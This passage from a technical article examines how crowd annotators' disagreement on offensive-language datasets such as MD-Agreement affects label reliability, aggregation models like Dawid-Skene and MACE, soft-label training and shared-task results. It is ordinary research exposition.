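The available evidence roughly supports the estimate for close votes. When Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new votes on each of 1,173 OffensEval tweets, the new majority differed from the original label on 75 of them, or 6.4%. Half of these changes were on the 113 tweets with a 3–2 vote, so about a third of the labels on those tweets changed, compared with fewer than 4% of the others. The comparison is only a loose one because the original labels didn't come from panels of five and many came from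 classifiers.

Labels can change in other tasks too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes 225 picture-sentence pairs, each with a single original label for whether the picture supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of five new votes matched 69% to 83% of the original labels, depending on the label. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the majority label stayed the same for 95.8% of 96 repeated comments, but the same three people voted both times. Their result shows that those three people were consistent, but it doesn't show whether three other people would agree with them.

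Majority labels from separate panels agree more often as the panels grow, but the improvement is slow. By the same estimate, two single votes on an MD-Agreement tweet match 71% of the time, the majorities of two panels of three match 79% of the time, and those of two panels of 25 match about 91% of the time. The majorities of two panels of five differ 18% of the time, and a requester would have to pay for five times as many votes to halve that. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends using a power analysis to calculate how many annotators a task needs, before drawing conclusions from the labels.

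Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers should report the reliability of the combined label as well as that of single votes. They define the combined label's reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between repeated rounds of labelling. When they repeated a word-similarity test, reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. They knew of no standard coefficient for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, but their definition still applies. With the estimates above, it gives a kappa of about 0.58 for MD-Agreement's majority labels, compared with 0.36 for single votes. The expected correlation between two panels' vote shares was 0.74, so rounding the share to a yes or no seems to lose a good part of the reliability gained from the extra votes.

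### The people who are outvoted

More votes make a label more repeatable, but they also make a minority of annotators less likely to decide it. If one in five annotators belongs to a group that sees a tweet differently, the group has a 6% chance of forming a majority on a panel of five and a less than 0.1% chance on a panel of 25. With larger panels, the group would be outvoted more consistently, and the dataset's higher reliability would look like an improvement.

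Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that the people who know most about a subject may be rare on crowd platforms. They cite research in which graduate students read gang-related tweets differently from annotators who belonged to the communities discussed in the tweets. Older adults are also scarce among crowd workers and may judge remarks about ageing differently.

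Majority voting can also make labels inconsistent, because similar tweets go to different panels. If two tweets use the same insult and 60% of the pool would call each one offensive, two panels of five will give them different labels 43% of the time. A classifier then has to learn from contradictory examples, even if every annotator judged the insult the same way each time.

These problems are worse if the majority repeatedly outvotes the same annotators. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for such annotators in three datasets by calculating Cohen's kappa between each annotator's votes and the majority labels on the same texts. For the emotion of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. Each annotator's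 own vote counted toward the majority, so their agreement with the other annotators must have been even lower.

A low kappa can mean carelessness, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant difference by gender or politics. The evidence on race is weaker than it looks because the statistical test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so some people may have been counted more than once. The gap is also small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26.

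*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models of how demographic groups judge whether content is unsafe. The model trained on majority votes was closest to the models for women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees, each the largest group in its category.

Nobody appears to have published this kind of analysis for MD-Agreement. The average annotator cast so few votes that each person's kappa would be imprecise, but a small group of annotators who regularly disagree with the majority should still be detectable.

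The outvoted judgements may be worth keeping even when they come from different people each time. Bazaid and Zubiaga read through some of their classifiers' errors and found 19 derogatory generalisations about women that had the majority label "not sexist". In 14 cases, one of the three annotators had called the comment sexist. Anyone with only the majority labels would have no reason to recheck those comments.

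### Experts, coin tosses and dropped tweets

A dataset maker who distrusts narrow majorities can ask an expert to settle them. This works well if the annotators missed something the expert knows, such as the meaning of a slang word or a rule in the instructions. If they understood the tweet and disagreed about whether it was offensive, the expert only adds a sixth vote that counts for more than the other five. Expert review would also be a lot of work for MD-Agreement, which has 3,062 tweets with a 3–2 vote.

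Discussion among the annotators is a gentler form of adjudication. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators first voted, then individually reviewed the majority labels and flagged those they disagreed with. They discussed the flagged cases as a group and usually reached a consensus. When they couldn't, they recorded "No consensus". They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when they all agreed that the answer couldn't be determined without more context. Discussion corrects oversights and preserves some disagreement, but confident speakers may persuade the others to give way, and the final label doesn't show when that happened.

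The choice of which labels to recheck also matters. *Digital Guardians* (2025) rechecked a test set of comments from German newspaper readers. The language model GPT-4o classified every comment three times, and three annotators then relabeled the 314 comments on which its usual answer differed from the existing label. Without seeing GPT-4o's answer or the existing label, the annotators changed about 64% of these labels, which raised the share of hate speech in the test set from 20.7% to 25.2%. So many corrections suggest that the original labels had real problems. But nobody rechecked the comments on which GPT-4o agreed with the existing label, so every change moved the test set closer to GPT-4o's answers, which gives that model an advantage over others scored on it.

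Tossing a coin for each 3–2 tweet is cheaper and avoids giving too much weight to a single vote, but it loses information, as Leonardelli and colleagues' test with random labels showed. Majority labels on these tweets would match a new panel's about 62% of the time by the beta-binomial estimate, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Using coin tosses for these tweets would lower the match rate across the whole dataset from 82% to 79%.

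Dropping the 3–2 tweets would raise the match to about 90%, but the remaining tweets would be a biased sample. The dataset would lose 41% of its "offensive" labels but only 23% of its "not offensive" ones, so the share of offensive tweets would fall from 31% to 26%. Keeping only unanimous tweets would lower it to 19%. Most of the disputed insults would be gone, and the remaining offensive tweets would be the most blatant ones.

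### Weighting annotators by reliability

Another approach keeps every tweet but gives some annotators' votes more weight. The best-known method is a model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each tweet has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. With two labels, the matrix is fully described by the annotator's chance of recognising an offensive tweet and their chance of recognising an inoffensive one.

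The true labels and the confusion matrices are both unknown, so a program estimates them in turn. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes the two steps. In the M-step, the program uses its current guesses about the tweets to estimate each annotator's accuracy. In the E-step, it uses those accuracies to update the guesses about the tweets. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the formula for the E-step, which for two labels and one vote per annotator comes to:

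P(offensive | votes) = π₁ ∏ h_j(v_j | offensive) / [π₁ ∏ h_j(v_j | offensive) + π₀ ∏ h_j(v_j | not offensive)]

Here π₁ and π₀ are the estimated shares of offensive and inoffensive tweets, v_j is annotator j's vote, and h_j is the chance that annotator j casts that vote given the true label. ∏ means the product over all annotators.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara vote on four tweets. The first guess for each tweet is its share of "offensive" votes.

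| Tweet | Ana | Ben | Cara | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offensive | offensive | offensive | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | offensive | offensive | not offensive | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | not offensive | not offensive | offensive | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The first guesses add up to two offensive tweets. Ana voted "offensive" on tweets 1 and 2, which together count as 1.67 offensive tweets. Her estimated chance of recognising an offensive tweet is therefore 1.67/2, or 83%. Ben's is the same, and Cara's is 1.33/2, or 67%. Each annotator has the same estimated chance of recognising an inoffensive tweet. For tweet 2, the E-step then compares 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.116 for "offensive" with 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.009 for "not offensive". The probability that the tweet is offensive rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

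After a second round, the estimated probability of the majority label is above 0.99 and Cara's estimated accuracy has fallen to 53%. The method has turned a two-to-one vote into near-certainty and now gives Cara's votes almost no weight. Cara may have been clicking at random, or she may have been the only one of the three who understood the dialect the tweets were written in. The method gives the same result in either case because the votes are the same.

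With more annotators, the method can overturn a majority. If two people with an accuracy of 90% vote against three with an accuracy of 60%, the odds favour the two by about 24 to 1. This is useful if the accuracies are right. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions behind them: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Two people who share a political view can break the second assumption by making the same "errors", which the program then treats as independent confirmation.

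MACE, a later model, is more explicit about why people dissent. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it for crowd work in which some annotators choose bad labels to maximise their pay (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013). The model assumes that, for each vote, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label by habit without regard to the text. Every vote that differs from the true label therefore counts as spam. A matching vote may also be spam that is right by chance. If an annotator spams 20% of the time and picks each of two labels equally often when spamming, 11% of their matching votes are spam. The program can also leave the hardest items unlabelled. According to ISI, the research institute that hosts the software, a threshold of 0.9 returns labels only for the 90% of items on which the model is most confident.

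Treating dissent as unreliability makes sense when a question has the same answer no matter who is asked, such as whether a tweet names a politician. It also makes sense when many workers are clicking at random and nobody has screened them. Neither condition fits MD-Agreement well, because the team asked workers for a judgement and its check tweets had already removed most of the careless ones. A model that gives dissenters' votes less weight would therefore mostly reward workers for agreeing with the majority.

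Muhumuza and colleagues offer some direct evidence on whether dissenters read carefully. HateXplain's annotators had to highlight the words that justified their label. For posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues paired annotators who chose different labels and compared their highlights. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. These annotators had evidently noticed the same thing and classified it differently. However, a short post with one slur contains little else to highlight, and the overlap doesn't show whether the annotators held firm views or wavered between two similar labels.

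Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) adapted MACE to allow a different true label for each group of annotators. In their model, NUTMEG, a vote counts as spam only if it differs from the label of the annotator's own group. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five votes each. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE got worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and lost little accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

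The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it exactly matched the model's assumption that everyone in a group holds the same opinion unless they are spamming. The model also requires each annotator's group as input, so it can't be used on MD-Agreement unless someone infers the groups from voting patterns. With only five votes per tweet, many panels would also have no member from a small group.

### Training on clear majorities

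Dataset makers who drop split tweets often do so to give classifiers cleaner examples. The 2021 experiments by Leonardelli and colleagues tested how well this worked on MD-Agreement, using BERT's F1 scores averaged over the three topics, with and without prior training on the 2018 collection. Half of the training tweets at each agreement level had an "offensive" majority.

| Training tweets | Number | MD-Agreement only | With the 2018 collection first |
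|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| All levels | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

The 900 unanimous tweets were as useful as all 2,700 together, probably partly because fewer of their labels were wrong, in the sense that more than half of the annotator pool would disagree with them. By the beta-binomial estimate, 900 unanimous tweets with this balance of labels would include about 15 wrong labels, compared with about 100 for the same number of 4–1 tweets and 310 for 3–2 tweets.

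BERT scored almost as well when trained on the 4–1 tweets as on the unanimous ones, even though the 4–1 tweets had several times as many wrong labels, so some label noise evidently did little harm. Unanimous tweets also tend to contain either obvious insults or nothing objectionable, which makes it easier to learn what offensive language looks like from a few hundred examples. The experiment changed the tweets and the quality of their labels at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the scores.

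The case for leaving 3–2 tweets out of a mixed training set is weaker. Adding them to the 5–0 and 4–1 tweets lowered F1 by 0.010, or by 0.004 after training on the 2018 collection. With a test set of this size, such small differences could be due to chance. The results also come from a 2018 language model trained on a few thousand tweets or fewer, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain from selected examples.

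Classifiers trained on majority labels can pick up some of the information that each label discards. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels alone. The share of new comments that the models labeled sexist rose gradually with the number of annotators who had done the same, from 12–14% of comments with no such votes to 78–80% of those with three. This is presumably because similar comments with borderline wording had received different majority labels in the training data.

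Split tweets still belong in the test set. Developers can choose training examples however they like because they can check the choice by testing the classifier, but the test set defines what the classifier is supposed to do. A moderation program will have to handle tweets that divide people, and leaving them out of the test would raise its score without improving the program. Leonardelli and colleagues recommended putting more 3–2 tweets into test sets, even though their best classifier was trained on none.

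## Training on vote shares and on individual annotators

A developer who wants to keep the disagreement can train a classifier on soft labels, to predict how a vote will split, or on individual labels, to predict how each annotator will vote. Either classifier can still return a single label when someone needs one.

### Soft labels and cross-entropy

Most classifiers output a probability for each label. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far these probabilities are from the target. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

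CE = −Σ p_j ln q_j

Here p_j is the target value for label j, q_j is the predicted probability of that label and ln is the natural logarithm. If the target is a majority label, p_j is 1 for that label and 0 for the other. If it is a soft label, p_j is the share of votes for label j.

The tweet about German tourists has a soft label of 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive. A confident classifier that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) = 1.23. An uncertain classifier that gives it 0.60 has a loss of −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67.

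| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The loss against the majority label keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty even on a tweet that split its annotators 3–2. If the classifier is trained on the vote shares instead, the loss for that tweet is lowest at a prediction of exactly 0.60, where it equals the entropy of the vote, 0.67 nats (0.97 bits). The developer can get a majority label from this classifier by taking whichever label has a probability above 0.5.

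Repeated labelling, which lists the tweet five times in the training data, once with each vote, gives the same average loss as training on the vote shares. Both methods use only a sample of the pool's opinions. For a 3–2 "offensive" vote, the beta-binomial model estimated that 53% of the pool would agree, not 60%. Such errors matter less in training than in judging a single tweet, because they tend to cancel out over many tweets with similar wording.

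Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on their sexism dataset in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. The table shows the averages for the two models. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels, and the last column shows how far the predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real share.

| Training target | Macro-F1 | Average error in the vote share |
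|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Soft label | 0.774 | 23 points |
| Individual labels | 0.774 | 22 points |

The differences in macro-F1 are smaller than the variation between some repeated runs of the same model. Predictions of the vote shares improved a little, but the three methods' errors were much closer to each other than to the error of a constant guess, which was off by 37 points. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on split comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A classifier that has learned to predict split votes will also predict them for some comments that everyone judged the same way. Neither soft labels nor individual labels let the models reliably identify which comments would split the annotators.

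### One output per annotator

A classifier has to predict each annotator's vote separately to keep track of who dissented. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs for doing this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, but most posts had only three votes.

All the designs used BERT, which turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. In the *ensemble*, the researchers trained 18 separate copies of BERT, each on one annotator's votes. The *multi-label* design had a single BERT and a final layer with 18 yes-or-no outputs, one per annotator. The *multi-task* design also had a single BERT, but with a separate final layer for each annotator. The shared BERT learned from everybody's votes, while each final layer learned only from its own annotator's. If an annotator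 hadn't labelled a post, training ignored that annotator's output for it.

For a new post, each design predicts 18 votes and returns the majority. The researchers compared these designs with an ordinary BERT classifier trained on majority labels.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.573 | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble | 0.640 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 158.4 minutes |
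| Multi-label | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 22.3 minutes |

The ensemble was the slowest and the least accurate, probably because each copy of BERT was trained only on the posts one annotator had labeled. The multi-task design scored best and took only slightly longer to train than the ordinary classifier.

The multi-task classifier's advantage came from flagging fewer posts. The two classifiers disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the majority-label classifier had wrongly flagged 58% of these as hate speech, often because they contained a slur or named a social group. The multi-task classifier also missed more hate speech. A developer could have made the majority-label classifier flag fewer posts by raising its threshold, so some of the gain of 0.022 may not come from training on individual annotators' labels.

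The 18 predicted votes also help show which merged labels are less reliable. The merged label was usually right when the votes were nearly unanimous, but much more likely to be wrong when they split. A platform could therefore send posts with split predictions to a human moderator. The spread of predicted votes matched real disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. However, a separate classifier trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well as the multi-task one, so a developer who only wants to find divisive posts may not need to know who cast which vote.

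The multi-task design was less successful when some annotators had cast few votes. On a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotions by 82 people, it beat the majority-label classifier on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 votes each, it beat the classifier on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Part of the problem was that the emotions were rare. Some annotators had no positive examples of an emotion in the training data, so the model could not learn when they would apply that label.

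### Annotator embeddings

With thousands of annotators, a separate final layer for each becomes impractical. An *annotator embedding* is a short list of numbers that represents one annotator's labelling habits. A single shared predictor combines it with the representation of the text, as in this formula from Xu and Jurgens:

p(y_ij | h_i, e_j) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

Here h_i represents text i, e_j is the embedding of annotator j, and φ is a function the program learns from all the annotators' votes. Softmax turns the output of φ into probabilities that add up to 1. The program also learns the embeddings, starting from arbitrary numbers and adjusting them whenever it mispredicts a vote. Two annotators who vote alike should end up with similar embeddings, even if they never judged the same tweet.

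This design needs less data from each person because the shared predictor learns to recognize offensive language, and the embedding only has to record how one person differs from the rest. To get a majority label, the developer predicts the votes of all known annotators, or of a chosen panel, and counts them. Jury Learning, a system that Xu and Jurgens describe, adds demographic information so that its user can choose the panel. A platform could then estimate how a panel with more women or more older people would vote. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the predictions for those people, and the dataset must include their backgrounds.

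### Clusters of annotators who agree

Another way to pool sparse votes is to group annotators who tend to agree. Belay and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, treated 1 minus kappa as the distance between them, and used a standard clustering algorithm to form three or five groups. They took the majority label within each group, trained a classifier to predict each group's label, and used the majority of the groups' predictions as the final label.

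They tested this on 15 datasets in African languages, Moroccan Arabic and English, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. An ensemble with one classifier per group had a higher macro-F1 than an ensemble with one per annotator on 11 of the 15. For example, the score rose from 0.240 to 0.514 on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and from 0.469 to 0.604 on the English emotion dataset with 82 annotators.

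One reason for caution is that the scores for individual annotators in the two English datasets came from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may also affect the comparison. Some of the majority-label classifiers used as a baseline also seem to have failed to train. The baseline scored 0.235 on the Pidgin data, almost exactly the score for labelling every post negative, and 0.265 on Mozambican Portuguese, which matches the score for labelling every post neutral. The paper also gives two different scores, 0.519 and 0.219, for the baseline on Yoruba sentiment.

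Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority labels, so the results don't show whether clustering predicts dissenting votes any better. Clustering also changes how much each annotator's labels count. The three Pidgin groups contributed 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 labels, but each group had one vote in the final decision. This could protect a minority view, or it could give a few erratic annotators as much influence as a much larger group.

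### Few votes from each of 800 annotators

All three designs have trouble with MD-Agreement. Its more than 800 annotators cast an average of at most 67 votes each, of which about 23 would be "offensive". In the multi-task design, each annotator's final layer has 1,538 adjustable numbers (768 for each label, plus two constants), far more than the number of votes available to set them.

Clustering has a different problem, because it needs pairs of annotators who judged the same tweets. Eight hundred people form about 320,000 pairs, but each tweet has only ten pairs of votes, which makes about 107,500 over the whole dataset. Even if no two annotators shared more than one tweet, two-thirds of the pairs would have no tweet in common. Workers labelled tweets in batches, so the overlap must be concentrated in even fewer pairs, and kappa can't be calculated for most pairs of annotators.

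Embeddings are the most promising of the three, since they let a program compare annotators indirectly. But MD-Agreement has no background information on its annotators. If it recorded that an annotator was a conservative who disliked swearing, a program could use the votes of similar people to help predict that annotator's. For each annotator, the dataset provides only an anonymous number and a few dozen votes, some of which the annotator might change if asked again.

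### The 2023 competition

A 2023 competition on learning from disagreement used MD-Agreement, the Brexit tweets labelled by Muslim immigrants and a control group, the Arabic tweets labelled for sexism by three people, and ConvAbuse. ConvAbuse consists of conversations between people and chatbots, which experts in gender studies labelled for abuse. Thirty teams submitted predictions. The main score was cross-entropy against the vote shares, with F1 as extra information.

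Three teams tied for first place on MD-Agreement with a cross-entropy of 0.472. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the competition, could say little about the teams' methods because none of the three submitted a full report. Two of them fine-tuned existing language models on several tasks at once. These are the scores of the leading teams and some others on MD-Agreement.

| Team | Cross-entropy | F1 | Use of disagreement on MD-Agreement |
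|---|---|---|---|
| Duxy, chencheng498 and king001 | 0.472 | 0.845–0.846 | soft labels, at least for the first two |
| eevvgg | 0.500 | 0.813 | how often each annotator sides with the majority |
| University at Buffalo | 0.508 | 0.810 | how divided annotators are on each topic |
| UMUTeam | 0.729 | 0.809 | none |
| Baseline: always "not offensive" | 7.385 | 0.534 | none |

If the test tweets have the same mix of votes as the whole dataset, a cross-entropy of 0.472 compares with about 0.64 for a program that gave every tweet a 34% chance of being offensive. No program could score below 0.34, the average entropy of the votes, and even that limit is out of reach in practice because nobody can foresee which five people will be on the panel. By the beta-binomial estimate, a program given the exact share of the annotator pool that would object to each tweet would still score about 0.44.

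The leading teams had therefore closed more than four-fifths of the gap between a constant guess and the best achievable score. If the estimate is right, there was little room left in 2023 to predict this dataset's vote shares better. Six of the 25 teams that submitted predictions for the dataset scored worse than the constant guess would have.

The results of UMUTeam and the University at Buffalo show what training on disagreement can add. Their F1 scores were almost the same, so they were about equally good at predicting the majority label. But UMUTeam, which had trained without disagreement, had a much worse cross-entropy, so its predictions must have been too confident on tweets that split the annotators. Cross-entropy has weaknesses as a score, but it should detect this kind of difference.

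Most teams ignored the identities of the annotators in MD-Agreement because those annotators had cast so few votes. Only eevvgg and the University at Buffalo used information about annotators, and both ranked higher on this dataset than on the other three. This is encouraging but weak evidence that such information helps, since the systems differed in many other ways and the three winners apparently did better without it.

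Teams had more options with the datasets in which the same few people had labelled everything. SafeWebUH got better results on the Brexit tweets when it used each annotator's group membership. It also found that predicting individual votes and then combining them gave a better cross-entropy than predicting the vote shares directly. But iLab, which gave each annotator a separate output, finished 19th on the same tweets. Its members argued that training a classifier to match an overall distribution can obscure the views of annotators in a minority. They may be right, but identifying which annotators dissented doesn't improve a score based on vote shares.

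### The 2025 competition

The next edition of the shared task, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), scored two tasks separately: predicting the vote shares for each text, and predicting the label each named annotator chose. Its four new datasets covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. None was about offensive language.

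The organisers also replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance for most vote shares. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the tweet about German tourists, a prediction of 0.95 "offensive" would have a distance of 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, and a prediction of 0.60, the actual share, would have a distance of 0. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 instead of 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1. They scored predictions of individual labels by error rate, or by average distance for ratings on a scale.

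Fifteen teams took part. This table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Dataset | Annotators | Vote shares, best | Vote shares, baseline | Individual labels, best | Individual labels, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
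| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony dataset is the most similar to MD-Agreement, with a yes-or-no question, hundreds of crowd workers and about five votes per text. The best system got 28.9% of individual votes wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than the baseline at predicting individual votes, even though the workers had cast about 186 votes each, almost three times the average in MD-Agreement, and the dataset recorded their age, gender, ethnicity and more.

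Results on the last two datasets were much better because the conditions were easier. The same four people had labelled nearly everything and explained their labels in writing, and the leading systems used those explanations.

The overall winner on both tasks was Opt-ICL. Its developers further trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, they gave the model as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit, followed by the new text. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the earlier labels produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. This fits what Orlikowski and colleagues had found with toxicity votes.

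The three best teams all predicted individual votes, then added them up to get the vote shares. Modelling annotators one by one can therefore predict a distribution well, at least when there are enough examples of each person's labels. However, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well the systems would predict the votes of new annotators.

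### Annotators who disagree with the rest

Keeping individual labels is supposed to help people who are outvoted. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, hid about 5% of the labels in each dataset, and measured how well each algorithm predicted each annotator's hidden labels. The algorithms included the multi-task design, versions of the University at Buffalo's 2023 system, methods adapted from film and product recommendations, and simple averages. One dataset was a part of MD-Agreement with 6,591 tweets and 500 annotators.

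For each annotator, the researchers calculated a disagreement score, which was the share of other annotators of the same texts who chose a different label. They also calculated the share of texts the annotator left unlabelled. They then used regression to estimate how each measure was related to the squared prediction error, scaled so that the largest possible error was 1.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in prediction error | 95% confidence interval |
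|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other annotators | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Unlabelled texts | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

When both the votes and the predictions are yes or no, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100 votes. The effect is modest but clear, and it persisted when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected people who gave fewer labels to be harder to predict, but this second effect was not statistically significant.

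The disagreement score doesn't distinguish firm minority views from careless clicks, which are impossible to predict, so the first result doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithms are biased against unpopular opinions.

The second result is compatible with the trouble that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had with annotators who cast few votes, because the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset. It can show that someone with 30 votes in MD-Agreement is about as predictable as someone with 100, but not that 100 votes are as informative as 5,000. Some of the algorithms may also have learned little about individuals. On a few datasets, the average of other people's ratings of a text beat every more elaborate method. If predictions for a person depend mostly on other people's ratings, the number of votes that person cast won't matter much, and dissenters will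 have the largest errors.

### Large language models as stand-ins for a panel

Lowmanstone and colleagues left out prompted language models because early trials were expensive and gave no better results. Other researchers have tested whether such models can predict the spread of human votes without training on individual labels.

The simplest method is to ask the same model the same question many times and count the answers, but this is likely to understate disagreement. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, repeated runs of the same model agreed with a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the annotators in MD-Agreement. The tweets were different, but the gap is so large that repeated answers from one model can't replace answers from five people.

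Researchers can also ask a language model to estimate the split. Bazaid and Zubiaga told GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. In another prompt, they showed it eight labels from one annotator and asked it to judge a new comment as that person would. With at least one of its prompts, the model matched the majority label better than any of the fine-tuned models on every test set. But it too often flagged comments about gender as sexist, such as religious advice on modest dress, even when it was given the annotators' definition of sexism. Vote shares from such a model could also overstate how many annotators would call these comments sexist.

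One team in the 2025 competition, BoN Appetite, combined several answers from a language model. On the irony dataset, this estimated the vote shares better than the baseline did (a distance of 0.466, compared with 0.518), but it got 41% of individual votes wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline. A model can evidently estimate fairly well how divided annotators will be without being able to predict which side each one will take.

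It's unclear whether reasoning helps models predict annotator disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite Ni and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback do this. But they also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that long reasoning mainly determines the model's answer and does less to match its probabilities to the human votes. Both findings are plausible. A few steps of reasoning may bring up an interpretation the model would otherwise have missed, but models usually learn to reason on problems with one right answer, where longer reasoning serves to rule out the others.

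Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model is asked to imagine being different people, the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, and the personas can exaggerate stereotypes. In research they cite, demographic descriptions explained only a small part of the variation in people's labels. A prompt that asks for the view of an older Republican may therefore produce a caricature, even though real older Republicans often disagree with each other.

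## Scoring a classifier against a single gold label

Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with the majority labels, however they trained it. If the classifier labels the tweet about German tourists "not offensive", that counts as an error, even though two of the five annotators chose the same label. The error lowers the score as much as missing an insult that all five annotators called offensive. The score therefore depends partly on how many tweets in the test set were labeled by a narrow majority.

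### Scores by agreement level

Leonardelli and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 by testing BERT separately on MD-Agreement tweets with 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. These are its F1 scores, averaged over the three topics.

| Training tweets | 5–0 test tweets | 4–1 test tweets | 3–2 test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

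Replacing unanimous training tweets with ones split 3–2 raised the classifier's score on 3–2 test tweets by only 0.015 and lowered its score on unanimous ones by 0.185. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* reports the same decline in scores as agreement falls for several other models, although the scores of 0.91 and 0.62 that it attributes to the 2021 paper don't match that paper's BERT results.

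The team suspected that a shortage of split tweets explained the much higher scores at OffensEval 2020, where most English entries had an F1 above 0.90. They took the 81 entries (out of 85) that had scored above 0.75 and rescored them on the 1,173 tweets for which they had collected five new votes each.

| Vote | OffensEval entries, average F1 | BERT on MD-Agreement, F1 | Share of OffensEval sample | Share of MD-Agreement |
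|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.915 | 0.860 | 76% | 42% |
| 4–1 | 0.817 | 0.768 | 15% | 29% |
| 3–2 | 0.656 | 0.574 | 10% | 28% |

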